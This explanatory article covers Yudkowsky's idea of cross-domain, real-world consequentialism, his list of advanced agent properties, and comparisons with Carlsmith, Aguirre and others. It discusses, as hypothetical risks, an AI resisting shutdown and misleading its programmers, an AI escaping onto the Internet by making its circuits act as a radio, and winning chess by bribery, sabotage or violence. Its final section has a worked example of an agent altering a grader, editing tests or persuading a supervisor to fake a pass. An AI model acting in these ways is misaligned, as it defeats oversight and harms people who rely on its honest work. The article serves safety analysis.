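# Cross-domain, real-world consequentialism and the danger of advanced AI agents

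## What does it mean to pursue a goal across domains in the real world?

Cross-domain, real-world consequentialism is the ability to choose actions for their predicted effects when the path from action to effect runs through several unrelated fields and the agent can use any means that works. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. He used it in *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in the now-defunct online reference work Arbital. There he asked what makes an AI powerful enough that its goals become a safety problem, a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. He listed several other abilities and offered this one tentatively, as "one shot at describing" what he had in mind.

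In this literature, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes, learns, models the consequences of its possible actions, acts, and observes the results. A domain is a class of problems that someone can aim an AI program at, such as recognising faces, playing chess or driving a car. According to Arbital's *Real-world domain*, each domain has its characteristic actions. Players win at Go by making good Go moves, and drivers get a car to its destination by turning, accelerating and braking.

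### Choosing actions by their consequences

A consequentialist agent, in the sense used here, does X because it predicts that X will lead to Y and it prefers Y to the alternatives. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* gives the example of people who go to the airport because they want to be in Oxford tomorrow, not because they like airports. According to the entry's summary, such an agent has to predict the outcomes of different actions, rank those outcomes, search for actions whose predicted outcomes rank high, and then output those actions. A weather model does only the first of these, so it is not a consequentialist, however good its forecasts are.

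In moral philosophy, consequentialism is the theory that people *should* choose their actions by the outcomes they expect, according to the glossary at LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. Utilitarianism is one version of it. Yudkowsky uses the word to describe how someone reasons, not how they should reason. In his sense, a strict Kantian who books an early train to be in time for a funeral is reasoning as a consequentialist, and so is a burglar deciding which window to enter through.

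The core fits in one line of probability. Write $P(Y \mid X)$ for the probability of the wanted outcome Y if the agent does X, and A for the set of actions that the agent is able to search. The agent then picks

$$X^{*} = \arg\max_{X \in A} P(Y \mid X)$$

that is, whichever available action makes Y most likely. The probability has to be read causally. Umbrellas go with rain, but carrying one is no way to bring rain on.

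Often an agent faces several outcomes of different worth, and then a bare ranking is too little to go on. Suppose a traveller prefers the early flight to the late one, and the late one to missing both. A taxi will certainly make the late flight; a motorbike has a 60% chance of making the early flight and a 40% chance of breaking down and missing both. The ranking alone does not settle which to take. If the early flight is worth 1, the late one 0.8 and no flight 0, the taxi wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If the late flight is worth only 0.5, the motorbike wins by 0.6 to 0.5. So under uncertainty a coherent agent needs a utility function U, which gives each outcome y a number, and it maximises the expected value:

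$$X^{*} = \arg\max_{X \in A} \sum_{y} P(y \mid X)\,U(y)$$

Yudkowsky did not want the concept to depend on maximising expected utility. According to a note in a draft preserved in LessWrong's revision history, that is a special case, and the consequences he cared about follow from consequentialism without it. An agent can be clumsy and have somewhat inconsistent preferences, and still choose actions because of the outcomes it expects from them.

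Both formulas apply to a chess program as well as to a person with a plan. The two differ in A and in the model that supplies the probabilities. A cross-domain consequentialist may consider actions in many different domains, and the events those actions set off may also lie in many domains. The selection need not happen at the top level of the system, since an internal process could also choose over a wide range of X, as Yudkowsky notes in Arbital.

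### Working backwards from the goal

An agent can look for an action that leads to the outcome it wants by working forwards or backwards. A chess program that looks far ahead works mostly forwards, from the moves it can make now to the positions they would produce. An agent that uses backward chaining starts with the outcome it wants, works out what event would bring that about, then what would bring about that event, and so on until it reaches something it can do now.

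Chimpanzees can plan a short chain of steps toward a goal. In *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, a 2007 blog post, Yudkowsky describes a 1970 experiment in which food sits in a transparent box, the key to that box sits in another transparent box, and so on through five boxes. A second sequence of five leads to nothing. The chimpanzee chooses between two keys, one for the start of each sequence, and can pick well by tracing the right sequence back from the food. Yudkowsky knew of no animal outside the primates that could do this, but a reader replied that cetaceans, corvids and octopuses can. The task stays inside one small domain, because every step relies on the same sort of fact, namely which key opens which box.

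In Yudkowsky's description of the cross-domain case, an agent wants Z. It works out that Y would cause Z, that X would cause Y, and that W, which it can bring about, would cause X. These four events lie in different domains, and each takes different knowledge to understand.

His worked example in Arbital has more steps. Someone wants milk, which is at the supermarket, and needs a car to get there. A rental firm has cars but charges for them. A chess tournament pays prize money, and winning it takes winning games, which takes making the right move now. The chess move is therefore a step towards getting milk. To find this plan, a planner has to know something about shops, roads, rental firms and tournament rules as well as chess, and has to see how each connects to the next. A chess engine is superb at choosing moves that win the game, but it has no representation of the later steps.

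Long chains are fragile. If each event depends only on the one before it, and there is no other route to the goal, the probability of the whole is the product of its links:

$$P(Z \mid W) = P(X \mid W)\,P(Y \mid X)\,P(Z \mid Y)$$

The milk plan has six links between the move and the milk. If each link has a 90% chance of holding, the plan works about 53% of the time, and if each has a 99% chance, it works about 94% of the time. One link in a field the planner knows nothing about is enough to make the plan fail. Pursuing a goal across domains is therefore difficult and takes more than a little general knowledge.

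Yudkowsky's other example is an AI that escapes from its computer onto the Internet by manipulating its use of working memory so that the circuits imitate a mobile-phone signal. The system would have to understand how memory accesses relate to a certain kind of radio signal, that phones exist and connect to the Internet, that the Internet has computing power it could use, and that other agents would try to stop it if they noticed. None of these facts is exotic on its own, but it is difficult to keep them all in mind and combine them.

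### When the whole world is the domain

A person can look at a beehive and a beaver dam and come up with a stronger dam that has a honeycomb structure. Bees and beavers can't do this, even though they build the hives and dams themselves. Yudkowsky compared the AI programs of his time to bees and beavers because they could play chess or Go, or learn a variety of Atari games with little setup, but could not relate such skills to each other or plan across them.

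A robot driver illustrates the "real-world" half of the phrase. Driving is already what Arbital calls a *realistic* domain, because the car has to respond in real time, its sensors and knowledge are imperfect, a deer may wander across the road, and tyres occasionally blow out. An ordinary robot driver handles all of this by steering and changing speed. If it instead started running a hedge fund and spent the earnings on hiring a human to drive the car, the car would still reach its destination. But the only domain wide enough to contain that option is reality as a whole, "where anything goes so long as it works".

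Realism, then, depends on how messy a problem is, while the real-world domain is defined by how wide the options are. An unrealistic task can also be pursued in the real-world domain. Chess is very unrealistic because it has turns, fixed rules and no hidden information, but a player who pulls faces to distract the opponent is playing it in the real-world domain.

### Three ways of being broad

People who call an AI "narrow" may mean that it knows about few things, that it can do few things, or that its goal concerns few things. The examples so far fall out differently on the three counts:

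| System | What it knows | What it can do | What its goal concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Chess positions | Make legal moves | The result on the board |
| Ordinary robot driver | Roads and traffic | Steer, accelerate, brake | One car's safe arrival |
| Robot driver with a hedge fund | Roads, markets, hiring | Trade, pay, employ people | One car's safe arrival |

The chess program is narrow in every respect, however deeply it searches. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined hundreds of millions of moves a second, but it considered only moves on the chessboard.

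The two drivers are the more instructive pair because they have the same goal but differ in what they know and what actions they can take. Modest goals, such as delivering a car or getting milk, don't limit the means used to achieve them. Knowing that a system's goal is "only" to deliver a car therefore doesn't tell us how it might do so.

Knowledge and action are harder to separate than the columns suggest. A keyboard is one narrow output, but a person who understands banking can do much more with it than a person who doesn't. Arbital predicts that a system able to learn new domains would, as a result, gain many kinds of real-world options. For much the same reason, Yudkowsky wrote that cross-domain, real-world consequentialism "probably requires generality", meaning a general ability to learn unfamiliar subjects.

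### Behaviour that fits an outcome without a forecast

Some systems behave as if they had foreseen an outcome, even though they cannot foresee anything. Yudkowsky calls them pseudoconsequentialist, and natural selection is his main case. Natural selection has no mind and no model of the world, yet it is roughly true that spiders weave webs because webs catch prey. Over millions of years, the DNA that survived was the DNA that had already built successful organisms, and the effect resembles design for a purpose.

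Natural selection easily crosses domains. Yudkowsky's 2007 post gives the example of a male squirrel that eats a nut. The squirrel digests it, stores part of it as fat, burns the fat through the winter, survives, mates, and months later has offspring that carry half its genes. No squirrel can foresee this chain of events, but its appetite still helps it reproduce. Natural selection produces this result through consequences that actually happen rather than through foresight, so it is extremely slow. A simple beneficial mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread through a gene pool, and complex machinery takes thousands or even millions.

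A program that learns the video game Pong by reinforcement learning, in which rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent, may be doing the same thing faster. It might have no model of what will happen if it moves the paddle, and might just repeat the policies that won last time, which works as long as Pong stays the same.

A forecaster and a pseudoconsequentialist can look exactly alike until the environment changes. When humans began to use birth control, natural selection did not respond, because it had shaped human desires for an ancestral environment in which sex led to children. A planner that wanted offspring and understood contraception would have adjusted at once. Similarly, an animal whose brain rewards it for calories keeps eating when famine is no longer a threat.

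One reader of the 2007 post thought a more precise definition would remove the distinction. If reasoning is the ability to respond to diverse conditions in ways that help survival, the reader argued, it is far from clear that complexes of genes are worse at it than people. That is fair on this definition, but the definition leaves out when the response comes, which is what matters in the birth-control case. A forecaster can change course before the first failure, while natural selection can do so only after a great many. The distinction is harder to draw for a trained AI, because training selects for past success and the resulting program may or may not make forecasts of its own, and a winning score at Pong is not enough to tell which.

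### Where the phrase comes from

The ideas behind the phrase are older than the phrase itself. The 2007 post already mentions "consequentialist reasoning, backward chaining from goal to action", and it contrasts the chimpanzee's use of boxes with the "cross-domain reasoning" needed to connect food with reproduction. In the same year, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found that existing definitions of intelligence converge on one idea, which MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) quotes: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

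In 2008, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", by which he meant steering the future towards preferred outcomes, in many domains, without using much computing power or other resources. In a follow-up that year, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he counted Legg and Hutter's wording among the closest to his. He also wanted a definition to allow for creative shortcuts. His example was that in real life, taking the opponent's queen off the chessboard by hand isn't an illegal move, so he was in effect describing the real-world domain, though he didn't call it that.

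Yudkowsky wanted to measure optimization in bits, by how rare equally good solutions are. Finding a solution that only one possibility in $2^{40}$ matches counts for 40 bits. A commenter named Toby raised the awkward case of writing ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so the task scores 9,999,999 bits. That is far more than writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song, even though the song is hard to write and a few lines of code can produce either string. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a short program for it comes to mind at once, but that it really would be harder for anyone guessing at random against a black-box tester. He conceded that his way of accounting for resources was "handwaving". MIRI still adopted the definition as a working one, while admitting that it was imprecise.

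The Arbital entries use the idea differently. Efficient cross-domain optimization is a quantity that a system can have more or less of, whereas cross-domain, real-world consequentialism marks a threshold past which particular safety problems arise. The entries drop "efficient" from the name and add "real-world", but they keep the bee and beaver examples that Yudkowsky used in 2008.

The exact dates of the entries are uncertain. LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* dates the Arbital writing on alignment to "circa 2015-2017", and the project ended in 2017, according to the 2025 announcement *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. In the revision history at the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site, a draft of *Advanced agent properties* that mentions the puzzling moves of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, seems to be older than the revision that introduced "cross-domain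 consequentialism" into the entry's opening discussion. AlphaGo became public in January 2016, so that passage most likely dates from 2016 or 2017. The "current, 'narrow' AIs" that Yudkowsky compared to bees and beavers were the systems of those years, though the copy now on LessWrong no longer includes the word "current".

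## Which other properties make an agent advanced enough to worry about?

Cross-domain, real-world consequentialism is one of more than a dozen abilities that Yudkowsky called advanced agent properties. He matched each ability to the safety problem it introduces. For example, an AI with no model of people can't set out to deceive them, so deception becomes a problem once an AI can model people, whatever else it can do.

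According to Arbital, an advanced AI is powerful enough both to make special safety methods relevant and to be decisive in events on the largest scale. One commenter asked whether both are required, since either seemed enough. Yudkowsky gave four examples of what might make an AI that powerful. It can learn domains that nobody built into it, it understands people well enough to manipulate them, it devises real-world strategies that people didn't foresee, or it performs far above human level, or at least perfectly, in every cognitive domain. Because any of these could make an AI powerful, he thought "advanced" had no neat definition by necessary and sufficient conditions.

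He also wanted to avoid arguments about words. His reply to a philosophy student who argues that a program can never be "truly intelligent" because it is merely mechanical was that the label doesn't matter if the program is building a Dyson sphere, a shell of machinery around a star. Another reader guessed that he avoided a mathematical definition because he feared that precautions based on it would start too late. That reader noted that a list of sufficient conditions, marked as incomplete, would avoid this problem.

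People may need to have solved the matching problem by the time an AI first acquires one of these properties, so Yudkowsky did not intend the properties as signals to start work.

### The properties and the problems they bring

| Property | Threshold | What it makes possible | Problem that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Absolute | Finding steps that help with almost any goal, such as staying in operation | When people forbid one strategy, the agent finds the nearest one they left open |
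| Strategic awareness | Absolute | Knowing that it is a program and that people can switch it off | Reasons to avoid shutdown and mislead programmers |
| Modelling of other minds | Absolute for agents in general, relative for realistic human psychology | Predicting what operators believe and expect to see | Concealment and manipulation |
| General intelligence | Absolute | Learning domains that nobody built in | Other properties on the list arrive unplanned |
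| Self-improvement | Absolute | Gaining abilities that it did not start with | Tests of the earlier version no longer cover it |
| Programming skill | Absolute | Working on its own code | Self-improvement, and reasoning hidden from people |
| Decisive material capabilities | Absolute | Factories that copy themselves quickly, mastery of biology, molecular nanotechnology | It can decide large events whatever its other abilities |
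| Options people cannot foresee | Relative | Solutions that nobody thought of | People can't list the dangerous actions in advance |
| Rapid capability gain | Relative | Passing several thresholds in a short time | Several new problems arrive together |
| Efficiency relative to humanity | Relative | Doing at least as well as any plan a person can think of | The AI can see any weakness that people can see |

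An absolute threshold, such as whether an AI understands that it stops running when its hardware loses power, stays the same however able people are. A relative threshold depends on what people can do, so it could shift if people got better at the task, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

An AI's ability to model minds matters at two levels of detail. A crude model of its programmers, as things with beliefs and goals, is enough for an AI to work out that they might get in its way. To manipulate them, it needs a realistic model of human psychology. Yudkowsky also worried that a sufficiently detailed model of a thinking being might itself be a being that can suffer, a problem he called mindcrime.

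General intelligence matters mostly because it leads to the other abilities. Yudkowsky listed self-improvement separately because nobody knows whether it requires general intelligence. He also described how agency could appear without any programmer intending it. If the parts of an AI can represent large computer programs, and something optimises those parts hard enough, agent-like processes may form inside the AI. Natural selection did roughly this when it optimised strings of DNA until some of them produced humans.

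Decisive material capabilities are the exception to the rule that an AI must be broad to be dangerous. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI learns to predict how proteins fold, inverts that knowledge to design new proteins, and solves enough engineering problems to build molecular nanotechnology. It would matter enormously even if it were poor at everything else. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a narrow system, has since made great progress on the protein-folding step. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre counts it among the kinds of AI he would like more of. Predicting protein structures was evidently not decisive by itself, so the example depends on the engineering that follows.

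Rapid gain can cause several problems to arrive before people have dealt with any of them, even if they might have handled each one separately. Yudkowsky pointed to hardware overhang, in which developers make up for a crude early AI by running it on a vast amount of hardware. Once someone finds a more efficient method, the better version can use all that hardware immediately.

### What people can foresee and what they can correct

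Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when it has options that people cannot foresee. This property is always relative to a domain. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) pointed out that a strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the board, because the novice can't imagine everything it might do. The same program is easy to contain in the wider world, since the novice knows that it won't knock over the board.

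Uncontainability requires a rich domain, one where more computing power keeps leading to better solutions. Noughts and crosses is normally too small to be rich because a person can explore it completely, but it becomes rich if the agent can bribe or distract a human opponent. A large domain isn't rich if it has only one good solution, the other options give no clue to where it is, and no feasible search would find it. A cleverer agent would do no better there than a person.

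In the strong version, people wouldn't recognise the solution even if someone showed it to them, much as an eleventh-century reader couldn't have made sense of the blueprint for an air conditioner. People disagree about how often this would happen. The entry on *strong uncontainability* gives human psychology as a likely case, because it is complicated and people have often been surprised by the tricks that work on it. The opposing argument applies where the rules are known. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry very precisely and understand where they come from, so no amount of intelligence should let an agent do what those rules exclude. Both arguments seem right about their own domains, but an agent working in the real world can choose which domain to work through, including human psychology.

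Efficiency is a more exact idea, and Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* divides it in two. An agent is epistemically efficient in a domain, relative to a person, if that person can't predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. Let $\hat{v}$ be the agent's estimate of some quantity v, and K everything the person knows, including the estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{v} - v \mid K] = 0$$

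The estimate may still be badly off, but the person can't improve it by moving it up or down. An agent is instrumentally efficient if its strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best one the person can think of in the same domain. With H for the strategies that people can think of, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi_{\text{agent}})] \geq \max_{\pi \in H} \mathbb{E}[U(\pi)]$$

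Chess engines already meet this standard in chess. According to Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, people without a machine's help can no longer find any systematic way in which an engine's moves differ from the winning ones. Efficiency confined to chess is no cause for worry. But an agent that was efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain would almost surely be superintelligent, and safeguards could no longer rely on it missing something a person would notice.

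### Knowing where the off-switch is

Strategic awareness is the property most closely tied to cross-domain consequentialism. According to Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an agent has it when it understands that it is an AI running on a computer, that it is surrounded by programmers it can model as agents, and that it, the computer and the programmers are all part of a complicated world that is relevant to its goals.

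Two problems arise once an agent has strategic awareness. If it knows that it can take no further actions once its computer is off, it has, by default, a reason to prevent shutdown. Once it can also model its programmers as having beliefs and goals, it has a reason to keep them from forming any belief that would lead them to shut it down. Yudkowsky concluded that researchers need workable methods for corrigibility, meaning an AI's acceptance of correction and shutdown, before strategic awareness emerges. He wrote that the first line of defence is for the AI not to be looking for ways to defeat the defences.

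Arbital also uses the off-switch to show how properties combine. An agent needs both strategic awareness and cross-domain consequentialism to resist being switched off, because it has to have information about the switch and choose its actions by how they would affect the switch and therefore its goal. A program with only strategic awareness might contain the fact that people can turn it off and never use that fact to choose anything. A chess program's consequentialism stays in one domain, and no move on the chessboard protects its power supply.

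General intelligence can lead to both halves, because an agent that learns new domains can also learn about its own situation. Strategic awareness could also arise if programmers taught an AI the relevant facts, or if an AI that specialises in improving itself became general enough to learn them.

An agent might not acquire both halves at once. Yudkowsky thought that a very rough grasp of the big picture might come before much skill with things like phones and Internet security, and might be enough to give the agent a motive. It would then have a reason to avoid shutdown but no good way to do it. This order would be fortunate, because people could probably spot a clumsy attempt. In the reverse order, an agent already good at planning across domains would only have to learn one more fact to have a motive. Neither half seemed close at the time. Yudkowsky wrote that machine algorithms were nowhere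 near reasoning about the big picture, even if someone tried to explain it to them, and that researchers therefore struggled to demonstrate most corrigibility problems without rigging the demonstration.

### How much ability, and how broad?

Other writers have made shorter lists, and they disagree about how capable and how broad a dangerous system has to be. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked which systems could end up disempowering humanity by seeking power for themselves. He settled on three properties:

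- *advanced capability*, which means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power when done that well, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion;
- *agentic planning*, which means making and carrying out plans towards objectives on the basis of a model of the world;
- *strategic awareness*, which means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy what the agent would gain from power over people and its environment.

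Carlsmith took the idea of strategic awareness more or less from Yudkowsky, whom he credits with a closely related concept, but gave it a sharper test. The agent should be able to predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also plan using the model of the world behind those predictions. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because, although it plans, its model covers only the Go board. A text predictor like GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, might have a good enough model of the world and still not qualify, because it might not use that model to plan.

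Carlsmith requires less capability than many others do. His phrase "some set of tasks" doesn't imply general intelligence, and the system may consist of many smaller ones working together. It doesn't have to maximise expected utility, modify itself or pursue a goal over long periods. Even a system that can only answer questions might count as a planner. He admits that his criteria include some systems too weak to threaten anyone, but he prefers including too many systems to including too few. Like Yudkowsky, he has never seen a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts that one exists.

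In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. By autonomy he means independence of action, by generality breadth of scope and adaptability, and by intelligence competence at cognitive tasks. He considers "human-level AI" a poor yardstick because people differ so much from one another, and because any AI that matched them in some abilities would be far ahead in others and far behind in the rest. Systems with one or two of the three properties are familiar. A self-driving car has a lot of autonomy but isn't very intelligent or general, AlphaFold is highly capable at one thing, and a personal assistant can be general without being brilliant or independent. In early 2025, Aguirre found high levels of all three only in humans.

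The two lists differ on a system that is superb at hacking and persuasion and plans with a good understanding of its own situation, but is hopeless at everything else. Carlsmith would count it as advanced enough to worry about, while Aguirre might not, or not fully, because it lacks generality. Carlsmith's list seems the safer guide to what could go wrong in this case, because an agent with money and people who trust it can buy or borrow many of the skills it lacks. Aguirre's list is better suited to his purpose of finding combinations of properties that people can safely build.

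His list also doesn't treat strategic awareness as a separate property. He includes self-reference, the ability to reason about oneself as situated in an environment, among the requirements for autonomy, though a system could work unsupervised for weeks without it. This grouping makes it harder to locate the off-switch problem, which depends on the system's knowledge of its own situation.

### Acting without a person in between

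Aguirre also considers oversight. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, he said that developers had largely solved generality but not autonomy, and that autonomy worried him most. A system that must keep asking for instructions can work only as fast as the person giving them. An autonomous one might run fifty times faster than a human, or as fifty copies in parallel, and no one could follow what it was doing. Yudkowsky also lists speed and unforeseen options, but he describes them as properties of the AI's mind, whereas how often a system must stop and ask depends partly on how people choose to use it.

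*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar concern from the perspective of research on fairness and accountability. It treats agency as a matter of degree and names four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone telling it how. Directness of impact is the degree to which it affects the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if built for a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it looks far ahead or makes decisions that depend on one another over time.

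Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. A person with a search engine types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the references and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does these steps itself. Delegating them saves the user work, but it also means the user no longer decides which papers matter. With fewer instructions about method, the system can search a larger range of solutions, some of which may be better than any a person would have found. Chan and colleagues mention the move that confused onlookers during AlphaGo's winning match against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

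Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which is central to Aguirre's account. Many factory robots operate for long periods without a human operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but not agents. Aguirre would presumably agree that such robots are harmless, but his reason would be that they lack generality and intelligence.

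The four characteristics don't include strategic awareness or a minimum level of skill, so the list covers harms that Yudkowsky's leaves out. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm contributed to higher rents across the United States, and work showing that recommendation systems trained over long horizons have an incentive to change what their users want. Neither harm requires strategic awareness. According to *The AI Agent Index* (2025), the same four characteristics create the new risks of AI agents, which can, for example, hack a website themselves, whereas a chatbot often does damage through a user who acts on its output.

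But the list also leaves out breadth. A chess program that plays online without supervision rates fairly high on all four characteristics, because nobody tells it which moves to make, its moves take effect directly, it aims at a measurable result, and it plans ahead. Yet it is no danger to anyone. The robot driver with a hedge fund would also rate high, so the four characteristics don't distinguish it from the chess program.

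### Very powerful agents or uneven ones

One commenter on the Arbital entry complained that Yudkowsky alternated between two views: that safety research should concentrate on extremely powerful agents, and that most of the difficulty lies at intermediate levels, where an AI beats humans at some tasks and loses to them at others. Yudkowsky often described problems as hard precisely because the agent was not yet efficient, especially at predicting people. But the line that provoked the comment mentioned inefficient agents only to show that some safety theory would still apply to them. Its example was a "genie" that could invent nanotechnology but whose makers had forbidden it to model human minds in detail. The commenter found this misleading, doubted most of Yudkowsky's specific guesses about which tasks would be easy for AI, and wanted control methods that work across a wide range of ability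 levels.

The complaint has some force. A list of thresholds is useful only for agents that have crossed some and not others, since an agent that is far superhuman at everything has crossed them all. For agents that have crossed only some, the order of crossing matters a great deal, and Yudkowsky says little about it apart from the remark about a rough grasp of the big picture. Still, nothing in the list requires an agent to be far superhuman at everything. Its absolute thresholds apply one at a time, and the genie is itself more capable in some areas than in others.

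Real AI systems have very uneven abilities, which researchers call "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the pattern as pockets of high competence and holes of high error across the space of tasks. A small change in the wording or format of a question can turn success into failure. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), six frontier models tried 85 visual problems, such as counting faces and regions in a picture. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 9 of them, or about 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Three human participants averaged 96.1%.

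A low score of this kind is almost no evidence about whether a model has strategic awareness or can plan across domains. People who can't count the faces in a photograph usually can't make complex plans either, but that correlation may not hold for AI systems. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI systems lack some of the processes underlying human performance, so human intuitions about how their behaviour carries over from task to task are badly wrong. Gaps in an AI's abilities shouldn't be reassuring either. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an AI that searches a part of the search space that people handle poorly could be unpredictable to them even if it is less competent than they are overall.

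Unevenness does blur the thresholds in one important way. If an ability comes and goes with the situation, there is no moment at which the AI acquires it, and a combination of two abilities becomes harder still to pin down. Suppose a model shows strategic awareness in a fraction p of situations and competent cross-domain planning in a fraction q. The fraction r in which it shows both can lie anywhere in the range

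$$\max(0,\, p + q - 1) \leq r \leq \min(p, q)$$

If each of the two abilities appears in 60% of situations, both appear together in somewhere between 20% and 60% of situations. If each appears in 30%, the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. Evaluators can't determine the actual overlap by testing each ability separately, so they would have to test for the combination itself.

The number of uses matters too. If the abilities coincide in a fraction r of situations, the chance that they do so at least once in n independent runs is $1 - (1 - r)^n$. If r is 1%, the chance is 63% over a hundred runs. A company may run a model millions of times a day, so a low rate per run is weak reassurance. But a long plan needs its abilities to hold from start to finish, and jagged systems are bad at that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that simple errors can derail them partway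 through a multi-step project. A jagged agent is therefore more likely to start a dangerous plan than to complete one.

One response is to grade abilities instead of setting a single threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, with several levels for each. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they criticised an earlier scheme for treating systems as either "narrow" or "general", and proposed five levels of generality, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task in every domain. Grades describe real systems more accurately than a single threshold does, but the difficulty remains, because a level records how many tasks an agent has mastered, and two agents at the same level may lack different abilities. For the off-switch, it matters a great deal whether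 an agent lacks knowledge of its own situation.

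## Why would such an agent be hard to control?

Yudkowsky argues across several Arbital entries that such an agent would be hard to control. His argument can be arranged into six steps, each of which depends on an assumption that a critic could deny.

1. The agent searches for means in many domains. This assumes that it chooses actions by their consequences, which not everyone expects of capable AI systems, and that it knows enough to connect one domain to the next.
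2. Real domains are rich, so they contain far more workable means than people can go through. This assumes that the messiness of the world gives the agent effects it can actually control.
3. Some of the means that work well harm people or take away their control. This assumes that the agent's goal gives those harms little or no weight. The step doesn't require the stronger claim that most goals favour gaining power.
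4. People can't list those means in advance. This assumes that the agent considers options its designers miss.
5. If people forbid one of those means, the agent takes the most similar one still open. This assumes that the prohibition leaves the underlying goal as it was.
6. Good behaviour from a weak agent doesn't carry over once new options come into view. This assumes that the agent behaved well because it had few options, or because it wanted to look good.

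### More ways to win than anyone can list

Rich domains are too large for people to explore completely. The Alignment Forum entry *rich domain* adds that the rules people know don't let them easily prove that some event is unattainable. In its ranking of examples by richness, noughts and crosses, chess and Go come lowest if they are pure logic, with nothing in the world except the board. Noughts and crosses in the real world ranks higher, and the human brain, the Internet and the real world as a whole rank higher still, in ascending order.

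Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* shows how many options a real opponent and a real room add to a chess game by listing ways to win one. The player could choose a move that is especially likely to fool this opponent, or could annoy them. The player could also bribe the opponent with candy or a promise of easy wins later, or bribe the referees with money. Other options are to switch pieces while the opponent looks away, sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated, or drug or shoot the opponent. In the most extreme case, a program escapes by turning its circuits into a radio, much as in the earlier phone-signal example, and builds a smarter agent on the Internet. That agent invents nanotechnology and rearranges the universe to look as if the program had won.

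Only the move that fools the opponent is an ordinary chess strategy. Several of the others harm someone, and an agent whose goal concerns only the result of the game has no reason of its own to avoid them.

The radio has a precedent. The *rich domain* entry mentions an old case in which an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a clock circuit used its transistors to form a radio instead. The algorithm had no concept of a radio and kept the circuit because it worked.

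Physical connections don't automatically give an agent options, though. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but Yudkowsky accepted that an AI presumably couldn't isolate any controllable effect of that pull. To quantify his claim that almost all real domains are rich, he said people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence can do things they can't foresee, if its options are more complicated than those of a program that only reports whether statements are provable in set theory. One in three is modest for a claim about "almost all" domains, but it is high enough to rule out a safety plan that depends on foreseeing everything.

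When a task has many harmful shortcuts, designers will probably miss at least one, even if they are good at spotting them. If there are 20 shortcuts and designers have a 90% chance of spotting each one, independently of the others, the chance that they spot all 20 is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. In a rich domain, they also don't know whether there are 20 such shortcuts or 2,000.

### Forbidding the best option

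Suppose a company asks an agent to get a suite of software tests to pass. The agent could repair the code, which would succeed with a probability of 0.70. It could persuade its supervisor to waive the test (0.80), edit the tests themselves (0.95), or alter the grader, the program that records whether the tests passed (0.97). The agent cares only about getting a pass on record, so it picks the option with the highest probability:

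| Situation | What the agent does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| It searches only code repairs | Repairs the code | 0.70 |
| It searches all four options | Alters the grader | 0.97 |
| The company forbids altering the grader | Edits the tests | 0.95 |
| The company also forbids editing the tests | Persuades the supervisor | 0.80 |
| The company also forbids persuasion | Repairs the code | 0.70 |

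The agent has the same goal in every row. In the top row it looks like an honest programmer because honest programming is the only option it can consider.

Making a penalty harsher doesn't help if it still covers only the same actions. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and altering the grader has an expected value of 0.97. A penalty of 0.03 on altering the grader lowers that value to 0.94, and the agent edits the tests instead. A penalty of 100 has the same effect, because it doesn't cover editing the tests either. The agent's choice also depends on how good the honest option is. If it could repair the code with a probability of 0.98, it would do so without any prohibitions.

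The example in the table turns out well only because the agent has just four options. In a real software company, the agent could also mark the failing tests as skipped, restore an old report from a day when everything passed, or swap in a library that reports success, and each of these would need its own prohibition.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern. If an agent's criterion ranks X highest, and the programmers add a penalty that they think covers everything wrong with X, the next-best option may be the one most similar to X that avoids the penalty. The next-best option tends to resemble X because whatever makes X effective usually makes similar options effective too, though this isn't mathematically guaranteed. For example, editing the tests scores almost as well as altering the grader because both tamper with the measurement.

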